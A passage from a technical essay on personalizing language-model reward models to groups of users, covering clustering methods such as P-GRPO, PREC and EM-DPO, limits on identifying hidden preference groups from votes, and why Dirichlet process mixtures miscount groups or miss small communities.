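Suppose one group's rewards average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reward of 0.5 gives an advantage of −1.5 for the first group and +1 for the second, so the program discourages an answer that is poor by the first group's standards and reinforces one that is good by the second's.

In the main test, a language model had to pick which of four movies a MovieLens user watched next. Wang and colleagues varied the number of demographic groups and replaced some users' group labels with random ones.

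| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, one group for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten k-means groups | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Ten groups, half the labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| Ten groups, all labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| P-GRPO, 20 k-means groups | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
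| P-GRPO, 50 k-means groups | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Assigning users to ten groups at random worked slightly worse than putting everyone in one group. When only a quarter of the labels were random, most of the gain from grouping remained. A company can therefore tolerate some misplaced users, but it can't expect arbitrary categories to help.

Accuracy was highest, at 76.1%, with 25 groups, and the gap was smallest with 20, which also had the best silhouette score. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at higher numbers to some groups having too little data. Some of the widening gap may be chance, because the best and worst of 50 small groups will differ more than the best and worst of ten large ones even if the model serves them all equally well. The overall benefit is also uncertain. In another comparison in the paper, again with four options, P-GRPO scored 65.8% and standard GRPO 63.8%.

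The same experiments tested variational preference learning, which places users on a continuum instead of in fixed groups. Its accuracy was 75.3%, almost the same as P-GRPO's with ten groups, but the gap between its best- and worst-served groups was 23.2 points, about twice P-GRPO's.

### Pooling a few labels from each person

A small number of groups may also help when each person provides little data. PREC begins by learning how a simulated robot moves, using recordings from all users but none of their ratings. It then alternates between two steps:

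1. Assign each user to the group whose reward function best explains their "good" and "bad" ratings.
2. Refit each group's reward function, giving full weight to its members' ratings and a small weight to everyone else's.

The small weight keeps a group with two or three members from fitting their mistakes too closely.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users, who put different weights on traits such as stability and energy efficiency. With 50 ratings per user and five groups, PREC's average silhouette score was 0.54. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the traits that determined the ratings. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62.

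They then trained one robot controller per group and measured how well it satisfied each user. With three or five groups, PREC did better than a single shared controller, a separate model for each user, and variational preference learning, both on average satisfaction and for the worst-off 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 28% of the ratings. These results support pooling data among similar people, but the users were scripted, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how much validation work PREC would save.

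Some users still fared badly. On the four-legged Ant robot, average satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%. Some of these users may have wanted movements that were hard for the robot to produce, so more groups would not necessarily have helped.

### Matching the share of votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* keeps a small set of reward functions without assigning people to groups. Each function has a weight and votes for the answer it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of votes matches the share of people who prefer each answer. If 70% of people prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough.

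The number of functions needed does not depend on the size of the population. Suppose a developer picks k people at random and copies each person's preferences into a function. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share among those k people has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k functions must therefore have an average squared error this low. With 25 functions, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points.

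Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough in general. The paper therefore uses a step-by-step approximation. It trains one reward function, measures where the votes differ from people's choices, and trains the next function on the differences. It then recalculates all the weights and repeats.

The paper tests this on four datasets: MultiPref (9,413 comparisons), PersonalLLM (263,256), HelpSteer2 (21,000) and summaries of Reddit posts (3,217). Human annotators cast the votes in all but PersonalLLM, which used scores from models. On each dataset, two to four reward functions matched the votes on new prompts better than any single function could by always voting for one answer. The gains tapered off after about six functions.

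A single Bradley–Terry model might do better than that benchmark suggests, because it can predict a 70% vote share directly. But a chatbot trained on its reward could still give the majority's favorite answer almost every time. Training a separate chatbot on each reward function in a calibrated set can preserve the disagreement. The system could then show several answers, pick a chatbot at random according to the weights, or let each user choose one.

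### People the list leaves out

A fixed list of groups has no place for people its designers did not foresee. K-means can hide these people because it assigns everyone to the nearest center, even someone who is far from all of them. Demographic groups can also miss differences in preference, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. If some young programmers on MovieLens developed a new taste in movies, Wang and colleagues' clusters would still group them with other young programmers, no matter how many choices they made.

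Efforts to remove extreme views can also remove a real minority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* shows that developers can drop reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the vote shares roughly accurate. Suppose 10% of people hold the opposite preference to everyone else on every comparison. The majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 10% of the time, and the minority's disagrees 90% of the time. A rule that removes any function with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's and raise the squared calibration error by only 0.01.

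A partial remedy is to keep the fixed groups and add an adjustment for each user. CARD does this with a small vector per user that changes the chatbot's word choices. In a test on writing news headlines, removing the user vector lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with what the person wrote, from 0.218 to 0.148. Removing the group adjustments lowered it only to 0.207. Personal vectors may therefore help someone who fits no group well, but the company would again have millions of individual variations to test.

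### Revising the list on a schedule

Defenders of fixed groups can reply that a fixed list can still be revised. A company could review its list every three months, with people approving each addition before it affects the chatbot. Reviewers could check whether the accounts in a proposed group are real, whether a known group has changed its preferences, and whether the new reward function encourages harmful answers.

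The company would first need a sign that a group was missing, and average accuracy is a weak one. Suppose newcomers make up 10% of an existing group, and the reward model correctly predicts 50% of their choices and 75% of everyone else's. Accuracy for the whole group falls to 72.5%, which the 800-comparison test described earlier could easily miss. Requests to change groups or opt out could be more informative, especially if many come from people with similar complaints. Errors that keep recurring on the same kinds of pairs could also be a sign of a missing group, as well as of a missing feature.

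The company could also run a Dirichlet process mixture on stored data and treat each new group as a proposal. The search would remain open-ended, but people would still control the deployed list. Reviewers would need a minimum group size to screen out single-person groups like those in Meilă and Chen's analysis, and that minimum would determine which communities could be considered.

Human reviewers may reject a group because its preferences seem strange to them, and the original designers may have left it out for the same reason. If users could propose groups, the process would depend less on what employees expect, but organized campaigns could exploit it.

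How much retesting a new group requires depends on how the system learns. PREC refits every group's reward function together, so adding a group could change all the others and make earlier tests obsolete. The step-by-step method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* leaves existing reward functions unchanged and adjusts only their weights. The company could keep its tests of the old functions, but would still have to check the new function and the new weights.

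Kim and colleagues set the number of groups before each experiment, and Wang and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work, so their results do not show how well scheduled revision would work. One predictable drawback is delay. With a review every 13 weeks and four weeks of testing, a community that arrives just after a review would wait about 17 weeks for its own reward function, even if reviewers noticed it at the next review.

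## Whether comparisons can reveal hidden groups and their number

Reviewers can approve a new group only if people's choices reveal it. That isn't guaranteed, because very different populations can produce identical comparisons. Even when the choices show that people differ, a program may report more groups than exist.

### The same votes from different populations

Suppose 1,000 people each compare a short answer with a long one, and the vote splits 500 to 500. Half of them may strongly prefer short answers and the other half long ones, or all of them may be indifferent and pick at random. If each person votes once, anonymously, the totals look the same either way.

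Voting on other pairs would not settle the matter. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for people who judge answers by a weighted sum of features. If half the population has the weights β and the other half has the opposite weights −β, a reward gap of g for one half is a gap of −g for the other. The share of votes for either answer is then

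0.5 × σ(g) + 0.5 × σ(−g) = 0.5

Every possible pair splits evenly, exactly as it would in an indifferent population.

A group can stay hidden in the same way when votes are lopsided. One person with weights β and one with weights −β vote, on average, like two indifferent people. So if 70% of a population like short answers and 30% like long ones, the expected votes on every pair are the same as if 40% liked short answers and 60% didn't care about length. Groups that aren't exact opposites, such as people who care only about brevity and people who care only about sources, don't cancel out, so enough varied comparisons could separate them.

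### Asking the same person twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third explanation for a split vote. In its model, some people have no preference but are forced by the interface to choose, so they pick either answer with equal probability. A 50–50 vote could then come from people who all waver between the answers, from two camps that never change their minds, or from people who have no preference. A developer would want to average out the wavering, personalize for the camps, and ask the people without a preference for more information. But if two populations produce the same anonymous votes, any test that uses only those votes to tell them apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

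Asking people the same question twice separates the camps from the waverers. Saravanan and colleagues code one choice as +1 and the other as −1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance of people's personal averages. It equals:

2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person's two answers disagree)

Suppose two equal camps favor opposite answers, and each person picks their camp's favorite 90% of the time. Two random people disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The persistent share of disagreement is therefore (0.50 − 0.18) / 0.50 = 0.64. If everyone wavers evenly between the answers, both rates are 50% and the share is 0. People without a preference also produce a share of 0, so detecting them requires a "no preference" button.

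The formula assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their tastes. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make disagreement look more persistent than it is. A longer gap between the questions reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, as some participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study may have done.

Collecting this information for every prompt would be expensive, so a developer would probably do it only for a small set of test questions. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, 512 single votes per question, plus at most 64 repeated answers and 64 votes with a "no preference" option, were enough to choose the right response reliably. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data. With the same thresholds and 95% confidence, it needs about 36,000 single votes, 9,000 repeated answers and 570 votes with the extra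 option for one question.

Persistent disagreement also doesn't prove that there are groups. Suppose people's personal rates of choosing the short answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Persistent disagreement is then 1/3, the same as for two equal-sized groups with rates of 79% and 21%. Two answers per person aren't enough to distinguish these populations. With four answers per person, 44% of people in the two-group population would choose one answer three times and the other once, compared with 40% in the evenly spread population. About 500 people would have to answer the same question four times for that difference to reach two standard errors.

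### Linking answers to different questions

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous votes hide more than the groups. If there are at least two types of user and a continuous rule links rewards to choices, no method can reliably learn from such votes which answer has the higher average reward. They also prove that M-estimators, which minimize a total loss over the data as standard reward-model training does, cannot recover how much the reward gap varies between people.

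Two answers from the same person, even to different questions, provide the missing link. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model to predict how likely one person is to make any two given choices. They then apply it to the same pair twice, as if the person had answered it again. This gives the variance of people's choice rates, which they convert into a variance of reward gaps:

variance of reward gaps ≈ variance of choice rates / (slope of the logistic curve at the average gap)²

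The conversion works well for mild preferences but not for strong ones. For two equal camps with choice rates of 90% and 10%, the variance of the rates is 0.16 and the slope is 0.25, so the formula gives 2.56, but the true variance of the reward gaps is 4.83. For camps with reward gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, the formula gives 0.24 and the true variance is 0.25.

Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct the training of a single model for everyone. In a simulation with three types of user, standard training favored a compromise, while the answers with the highest average reward lay nearer the two outer types. The correction moved the model toward those answers. The correction doesn't identify the types, and a large variance could come from a continuum of preferences rather than distinct groups.

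If many comparisons can be linked to each person, a program can estimate that person's tastes directly. As Chidambaram and colleagues point out, the pairs must differ in enough ways to determine how much weight the person gives each feature. With 32 features, each person must make at least 32 suitably varied comparisons, and many more if their choices are noisy. A service with user accounts can link each person's answers, but this method doesn't work on a dataset with one anonymous vote per person.

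### Choosing among three answers

Another solution is to show each person three answers and ask for a favorite. Suppose people who like short answers give rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and people who like long answers give them −2, 0 and 2. The table shows how four populations would vote.

| Population | Short over medium | Short over long | Medium chosen from all three |
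|---|---|---|---|
| 50% like short, 50% like long | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% like short, 30% like long | 65% | 69% | 12% |
| 40% like short, 60% are indifferent | 65% | 69% | 25% |

Pairwise votes can't distinguish the first population from the second, or the third from the fourth, but the three-way vote can. People with strong tastes rarely choose the medium answer, while indifferent people choose it a third of the time. A single group that disliked medium answers could also produce the medium answer's 12% share, but that group would choose short over medium 79% of the time.

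Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, economists who studied consumer choice. It proves that one choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many people is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Rewards are weighted sums of known features, and people choose according to the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model.
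- The features vary freely, including around the point where all the options are alike.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. Normal distributions satisfy this.
- People's tastes are independent of the options they see.

The last condition probably doesn't hold for chatbot users, because they write their own prompts. Someone who wants sources may ask more factual questions than others. Developers could assign prompts at random to paid raters, but that wouldn't help them find a group that exists only among users.

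Chidambaram and colleagues use three-way choices in an algorithm called EM-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO infers an answer's reward from how much more likely the answer has become during training. EM-DPO combines this with expectation–maximization:

1. Make K copies of the starting language model, one for each group, and give the groups equal shares of the population.
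2. For each person, multiply each group's share by the probability that its model assigns to all of the person's choices. Divide by the total to get the probabilities of membership.
3. Set each group's new share to the average of these probabilities across people.
4. Retrain each group's model on everyone's choices, weighted by their probability of belonging to that group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

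To test the theory, the researchers simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and recorded only one choice from each simulated user. They scored each personality with whichever trained model served it best.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
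| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was still far below that achieved with the true group labels. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower than with a single model. Even if unlimited data would identify the groups, an algorithm may not find them in a real dataset. Shirali and colleagues object that expectation–maximization adds complexity and lacks guarantees, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that its results depend on the starting point. Developers also have to choose K, the number of groups.

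### Rankings that are too short

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that three answers may still be too few to identify the groups. They study mixtures of Plackett–Luce models, the type that Caron and colleagues used for Irish degree applications. Adapting an earlier theorem, they state that k groups are not identifiable from rankings of m answers when m is at most 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four answers, and five groups need at least ten.

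In their example, two equal groups rank four answers, one as A, B, C, D and the other as B, A, D, C. If people rank only three of the answers at a time, the results are the same as for two equal groups that rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The short rankings show that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not whether those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Having people rank all four answers would reveal this, as would linking each person's choices on the two pairs.

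The theorem behind EM-DPO requires only three options for any number of groups, which is compatible with this result because the two make different assumptions. Li and colleagues' limit applies to one fixed set of answers, to which each group can give any rewards. Fox and colleagues allow an unlimited number of different sets and assume that the same weights on known features explain people's choices in all of them, so what a program learns from one set helps it interpret the next. A reward model also learns from many prompts, but its developers don't know the right features in advance.

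MoPLEx, Li and colleagues' algorithm, lengthens the rankings without asking people for more judgments. It generates extra answers with a base model, a language model not yet trained on people's preferences, and places them below all the answers that people ranked. When the researchers checked this placement with trained ranking models, over 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones. They prove that the longer rankings make the groups identifiable, but the proof allows a generated answer to rank near the top, whereas the training data always place it below the answers that people ranked. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the added answers supply the missing information.

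MoPLEx nevertheless did well in tests. One test used rankings of four answers by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and treated each criterion as a group. MoPLEx assigned 71% of the rankings to the right criterion, while EM-DPO and two similar methods assigned about 27% correctly, barely better than guessing. In another test, with pairwise choices from 12 demographic profiles, MoPLEx scored 57% and the others 18–20%.

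Longer rankings explain only part of this success. In the test with four criteria, MoPLEx predicted the order of 75.0% of answer pairs, and EM-DPO predicted 59.3%. Without the generated answers, each ranking had only four answers, too few to identify four groups under the theorem, but MoPLEx still scored 70.7%. The researchers also selected rankings on which the criteria disagreed, and they gave MoPLEx the correct number of groups. They leave adjusting that number over time to future work.

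### How long people take to choose

Response times, which Sun and colleagues used to adapt to individual newcomers, are another clue. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them when each anonymous person makes only one choice.

They assume the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's evidence wanders randomly while drifting toward the answer they prefer, and the person chooses an answer when the evidence reaches that answer's threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster. The choices alone, without response times, follow the Bradley–Terry rule. If everyone has the same thresholds, people who pick their favorite 90% of the time take about 73% as long on average as indifferent people, so the two kinds of 50–50 population would differ in speed.

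Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold mainly from the fastest responses. They then weight each choice according to how long it took and average the weighted choices. If an indifferent person takes one unit of time on average, a choice made in 0.1 units gets a weight of about 9, and one made in 0.25 units about 3. They prove that this average converges to the population's true average preference, whatever the mix of people. In the first section's example, where 70% mildly preferred one option and 30% strongly preferred the other, the method could correctly find that the average favors the minority's choice.

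The estimator doesn't reveal who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. An average of zero could still come from two opposed camps or an indifferent population, although a developer could check the response times for signs of strong feelings. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person with strong tastes can look like an indifferent one. With chatbots, response times also include the time spent reading long answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. In their tests on synthetic data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards, the method outperformed estimates based on choices alone. But standard datasets for training language models don't include response times.

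### Why a Dirichlet process mixture finds too many groups

Even when the data are rich enough to identify the groups, a Dirichlet process mixture, which lets the number of groups grow, may count them wrongly. *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows this with data drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixture correctly assumes that each group is normal with variance 1, and its concentration parameter α is 1. As the data grow, the probability it assigns to there being only one group goes to 0, when it should approach 1.

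Part of the reason lies in the Chinese restaurant process. For n people, the formula from the earlier section gives these prior odds for one particular person being alone, compared with everyone being together:

α / (n − 1)

Any of the n people could be the one who is alone, so the total odds are αn / (n − 1), which is close to α in a large population. Doubling the population about halves each person's odds of splitting off but doubles the number of people who could. Splitting off two people adds odds of about α/2, three people about α/3, and so on, and the sum keeps growing with the population.

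The data don't provide enough evidence against these splits. Most people's answers fit their real group better than a new one, but a few people have unusual answers by chance, and a new group fits those much better. The ratio of the probability of a person's answers under a new group to their probability under the real group averages exactly 1 over the real group's members. A sweep of Gibbs sampling that starts with everyone correctly in one group should therefore split off up to about α people on average, regardless of population size.

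Miller and Harrison's elementary proof uses only splits that separate one person from the rest. These are enough to keep the probability of a single group below about 74% in large samples. Adding splits that separate two, three and more people drives that probability to 0. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data this takes.

*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, a longer 2013 paper by the same two authors, extends the argument to many other models, including essentially all those for discrete data. The conclusion is weaker, because the probability of the true number does not converge to 1 but need not fall to 0. People's answers to a fixed list of comparisons are discrete, and every set of answers is possible under the Bradley–Terry model, so the result should apply to preference groups. This is an inference, and it assumes that α and the list of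 comparisons stay the same.

Miller and Harrison describe this as a misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a defect in them. The model assumes an unlimited number of groups, which implies that more will appear as the population grows. Its predictions for the whole population can still become accurate because the needless groups are tiny. These groups matter more if a company trains a reward function for each one or tells reviewers that a new community has arrived.

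### Remedies and their conditions

One remedy is to estimate α instead of fixing it, as Caron and colleagues did with Irish applicants. If a few groups explain a large population, the estimate of α falls toward zero, making needless splits less likely. Miller and Harrison suspected that this would not remove the error. But Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues report in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) that Ascolani and colleagues have since proved that, under mild assumptions, a suitable prior on α can make the estimated number of groups converge to the true number.

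Another method is to put a prior on the number of groups. The program might start with a 10% chance of one group, 9% of two and 8.1% of three, then update these probabilities from the data. This model is called a mixture of finite mixtures. Miller and Harrison recommend it and say it can be run with almost the same Gibbs sampler. Its estimate converges to the true number of groups if the model of each group is correct and different mixtures always produce different data. Anonymous pairwise votes don't meet the second condition when groups have opposite tastes, so the prior can't make up for the missing information about the groups.

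Developers can also merge groups afterward. Alamichel and colleagues extend a procedure by Guha and colleagues that removes very small groups and combines groups with nearly identical parameters. The procedure provably finds the true number of groups, but its cutoffs depend on how quickly the model's estimates improve with more data. Developers would need to know this rate for their own model, and Guha and colleagues worked it out for normal distributions. Deleting groups below some size is easier but has no such guarantee.

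Setting a generous upper limit on the number of groups doesn't avoid the problem either. Alamichel and colleagues prove that some common mixture models with a finite limit fail to find the true number when the limit is too high. The surplus groups' shares of the population shrink toward zero under certain conditions, but the model can still assign people to them. The advice to start with too many reward heads and remove the redundant ones therefore needs a clear rule for which to remove.

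All these guarantees assume that people come from a fixed mixture of groups. A community that first appears after a year breaks that assumption.

### How large the error is in practice

*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) measured the error in simulations. The researchers drew points in two dimensions from four normal distributions, the smallest supplying 1% of the data, and generated 50 datasets at each sample size. With 500 points, Dirichlet process mixtures and mixtures of finite mixtures gave fairly similar results. With 10,000 points, the Dirichlet process mixtures tended to find more than four groups, mostly by adding tiny ones. The researchers had put a prior on α, but this remedy didn't remove the error at that sample size.

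The error also depended on how the researchers reduced thousands of sampled groupings to one. Two summary methods gave exactly four groups in all 50 of the larger datasets. One of them picks the grouping with the smallest expected variation of information, a measure of how much two groupings differ. Another method produced 161 groups on one dataset, largely because it created small groups where the real ones overlapped. A company that reports a single number of groups should choose its summary method as carefully as it chooses α.

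### When the model of a group is wrong

The simulations above used the correct shape for each group. Chaumeny and colleagues then fitted a simpler model that couldn't represent correlations between the two dimensions, although one of the four real groups was correlated. With 10,000 points, the better summaries usually gave seven groups, because the model used four simple groups to approximate the correlated one. A mixture of finite mixtures had the same error, since its guarantee also depends on having the right model.

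More data would make this worse. Chaumeny and colleagues describe a theorem by Cai and colleagues, which shows that, under certain technical conditions, the inferred number of groups grows without limit as the data grows if the model of each group is wrong. The probability that the mixture assigns to any fixed number of groups eventually falls to zero. This happens because extra groups make the approximation more accurate, and a larger dataset can justify adding groups for smaller improvements.

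Preference groups are likely to have this problem because their members are not identical. Suppose members pick the short answer 90% of the time on average, but their personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each person makes 20 comparisons, the number of short answers they pick would have a variance of 2.75 across members, compared with 1.8 if everyone had the same rate. With 100 members, that difference is about 3.5 standard errors. A model that gives all members of a group the same reward function would likely fit the data better by splitting them, even though their tastes form one continuous cluster.

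When each group has a neural reward model, the number of groups is even harder to interpret. The theorems cover standard statistical distributions, so applying them to neural reward models is an inference. A neural network can represent complicated tastes, but the model can still be wrong about how people choose. Some people get tired, favor whichever answer appears first, or choose less carefully than others. Two people with the same values might pick the better-sourced answer 90% and 70% of the time because one reads more closely, and the program could put them in different groups.

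The guarantee for a prior on the number of groups doesn't transfer directly to neural networks either. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same rewards, so the program would have to compare groups by their rewards rather than their weights. The program would also use the marginal likelihood to decide whether to open a new group, but this is hard to calculate for a large network and would have to be approximated. Changing the approximation, the network's size or the amount of training could therefore change the number of groups even if the users stayed the same.

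A coarsened posterior is one way to allow for a slightly wrong model, because it requires the model to match the data only approximately. Alamichel and colleagues cite work that used this method to infer the number of groups in skewed data that normal distributions fit poorly. Developers would have to decide how much mismatch to allow, and allowing too much could hide a real group.

Developers can test a proposed group more practically by checking whether it predicts choices that the program wasn't trained on, and whether it reappears with different settings and starting points. The large groups of Irish applicants reappeared, while the tiny ones didn't. But a tiny group may be a real community with few members, so developers can't treat every unstable group as noise.

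## How small a new community can be and still be found

In a Dirichlet process mixture, the CRP prior favors large existing groups over small ones, whether the small group is a real community or spurious. The formula for this advantage can be used to calculate how much evidence a community's members must supply to overcome it.

### The evidence each member must supply

Suppose m people might form their own community inside a group of n. The formula for the probability of a grouping has a factor of α × (size − 1)! for every group. Splitting the group therefore replaces α(n − 1)! with α(m − 1)! × α(n − m − 1)!, and everything else cancels:

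prior odds of splitting = α × (m − 1)! × (n − m − 1)! / (n − 1)!

To overcome these odds, the members' answers must be more probable under a separate reward function by a factor of at least one over the odds. Factors this large are easier to handle in nats (natural-log units). Evidence of x nats multiplies the odds by e^x, so 6.9 nats is a factor of about 1,000.

Each comparison provides, on average, evidence equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the community's choice rate and the larger group's. If members pick the better-sourced answer 90% of the time and everyone else picks it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. The table uses α = 1 and a group of 1,000.

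| Community size | Nats needed per member | Comparisons each, 90% against 10% (1.76 nats) | 90% against 50% (0.37 nats) | 70% against 50% (0.08 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 4 | 19 | 84 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4 | 17 | 76 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2 | 11 | 48 |

Most of this evidence is needed to identify the members. The prior odds that some five people form a separate community are about 1 in 5, but the prior divides that probability among the 8 trillion possible sets of five people from a group of 1,000. For a small community of m people in a group of n, where m is at least five, each member needs about ln(n/m) + 1 nats of evidence, so the amount depends on the community's share of the group. If the community stays at five people while the group grows to a million, each member needs about 13 nats, or 36 comparisons at 0.37 nats each.

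The table assumes that the new group's choice rate is already known. Learning one unknown rate requires about 1.8 more nats from a lone user, about 0.5 more from each member of a group of five, and less than 0.1 more from each member of a group of fifty. Learning a reward function with many features requires more nats, which further disadvantages small communities.

### Communities that a one-at-a-time method misses

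A greedy pass opens a group only if its first member alone supplies 6.9 nats of evidence, whereas joint inference over fifty members needs only 4.0 nats from each. A typical comparison supplies 0.37 nats, so a greedy pass would miss a community of fifty whose members each made 11 to 18 such comparisons, even though their combined answers justify a new group.

Gibbs sampling can sometimes take an improbable first step, but it also struggles when one person's answers reveal little about what the community wants. Suppose everyone judges two pairs on each of seven topics. Fifty people share a favorite kind of answer on each topic and pick it 90% of the time, while the other 950 choose at random. With a uniform prior on each of the seven rates, the fifty people's combined answers favor a separate group by more than 10^17 to 1, even after the penalty for not knowing the rates in advance. But when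 the sampler considers a typical member alone, it has only about a 0.3% chance of opening a new group. If it opens one, the group will usually vanish before enough others join. *Particle Gibbs Split-Merge Sampling for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2015) describes this obstacle as "a long chain of lower probability configurations" between the merged grouping and the split one.

Jain and Neal (2004), in *A Split-Merge Markov Chain Monte Carlo Procedure for the Dirichlet Process Mixture*, avoid the chain by moving many people at once. A split works as follows:

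1. Pick two people at random. If they are in the same group, propose to split it. If they are in different groups, propose to merge them.
2. For a split, put the two people in separate provisional groups and assign the other members to either one at random.
3. Run a few Gibbs sweeps that move members only between these two groups.
4. Run one last sweep to produce the proposed split, and record how probable that sweep was.
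5. Accept or reject the whole split. The test combines the prior odds above, the probability of everyone's answers under each grouping, and a correction for how easily the program could propose the move and its reverse.

A small community has fewer chances to be detected. If you pick two people at random from the 1,000, exactly one of them will belong to a community of fifty about 9.5% of the time, but to a community of five only 1% of the time.

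Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, extended the split-merge method to some models whose marginal likelihood has no simple formula. They tested it on six body measurements from 74 beetles of three species, without giving the program the species labels. Gibbs sampling started with all the beetles in one group and left them there for 5,000 iterations. The split-merge program found three groups in the right proportions within twenty iterations. With priors better suited to the measurements, Gibbs sampling also found the species quickly, but then got stuck in a less probable division into two groups. Jain and Neal recommend alternating split-merge moves with ordinary Gibbs sweeps, which make small corrections. They suspect that split-merge moves may fail with hundreds of dimensions, which a reward model might have, but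 they had not seen this happen.

A sampler can take a long time to find even a fairly large minority. In *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models*, Ascolani, Manildo and Zanella (2025) drew 2,000 points from two overlapping normal distributions, with 10% from the smaller one. They set the number of groups to two and started the sampler 100 times from random assignments. After the equivalent of 150 Gibbs sweeps, most runs were still far from the 90–10 division. Their own sampler reached it much sooner by picking a pair of groups and moving points between them in the same direction until it rejects a move. For n points in a simplified case where the data carry no information, their analysis suggests that this cuts the number of single-point updates needed from order n² to order n.

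### Changing the prior

Better sampling finds communities that are already probable under the model. Developers can also change the prior, most simply by raising α. However, α appears only once in the formula for the prior odds, so its benefit doesn't grow with the number of members. Raising it from 1 to 100 adds a total of 4.6 nats to the log prior odds of a new community, which matters a great deal for a community of one person but very little for a community of fifty.

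The Pitman–Yor process changes the seating rule itself. It has a discount δ between 0 and 1, and when n users already form K groups:

P(the newcomer joins group k) = (n_k − δ) / (n + α)

P(the newcomer opens a new group) = (α + δK) / (n + α)

Setting δ to 0 gives the CRP. A positive δ moves a little probability from each existing group to the chance of starting a new one, so new groups become more likely as the number of groups grows. The expected number of groups then follows a power law, growing like n^δ instead of ln(n). With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the expected number is about 69 at 1,000 users and 2,255 at a million, compared with 7.5 and 14.4 under the CRP. In the long run, half of the groups would contain just one person.

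Ascolani and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the probability of a whole grouping, and the evidence needed per member follows from it. The last row is for a population that already has 25 groups.

| Prior | 1 member | 5 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, α = 1 | 6.9 nats | 6.3 nats | 4.0 nats |
| CRP, α = 10 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| CRP, α = 100 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Pitman–Yor, α = 1, δ = 0.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

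Both changes mainly help lone users. A community of fifty gains almost nothing from either.

A hierarchical Dirichlet process can help more if developers know roughly where a community might be. It gives each country, for example, its own CRP, and lets all countries share one list of reward functions. A new group in one country either takes a reward function already on the list or adds a new one. Five like-minded people in a country with 60 users then have to stand out from 55 others instead of 995. They need about 3.4 nats each, or 4.1 if their reward function is new and there are already 25 groups across all the countries. But the hierarchy makes things worse for a scattered community. If the five people live in five such countries, each has to separate alone and needs about 7.3 nats.

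Hierarchical models are hard to sample too. *A Split-Merge MCMC Algorithm for the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (2012) describes a test on synthetic data in which Gibbs sampling settled on four topics. Adding split-merge moves led to a better fit with five.

A small group can also borrow part of its reward function from a larger one. Suppose five members' answers imply a weight of 2 for sources, while the larger group's weight is 0. If the model treats the two as equally informative, it will estimate the small group's weight as 1. This makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in the five members' answers, but it also makes a truly unusual community look more like the larger group.

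### Choosing more informative comparisons

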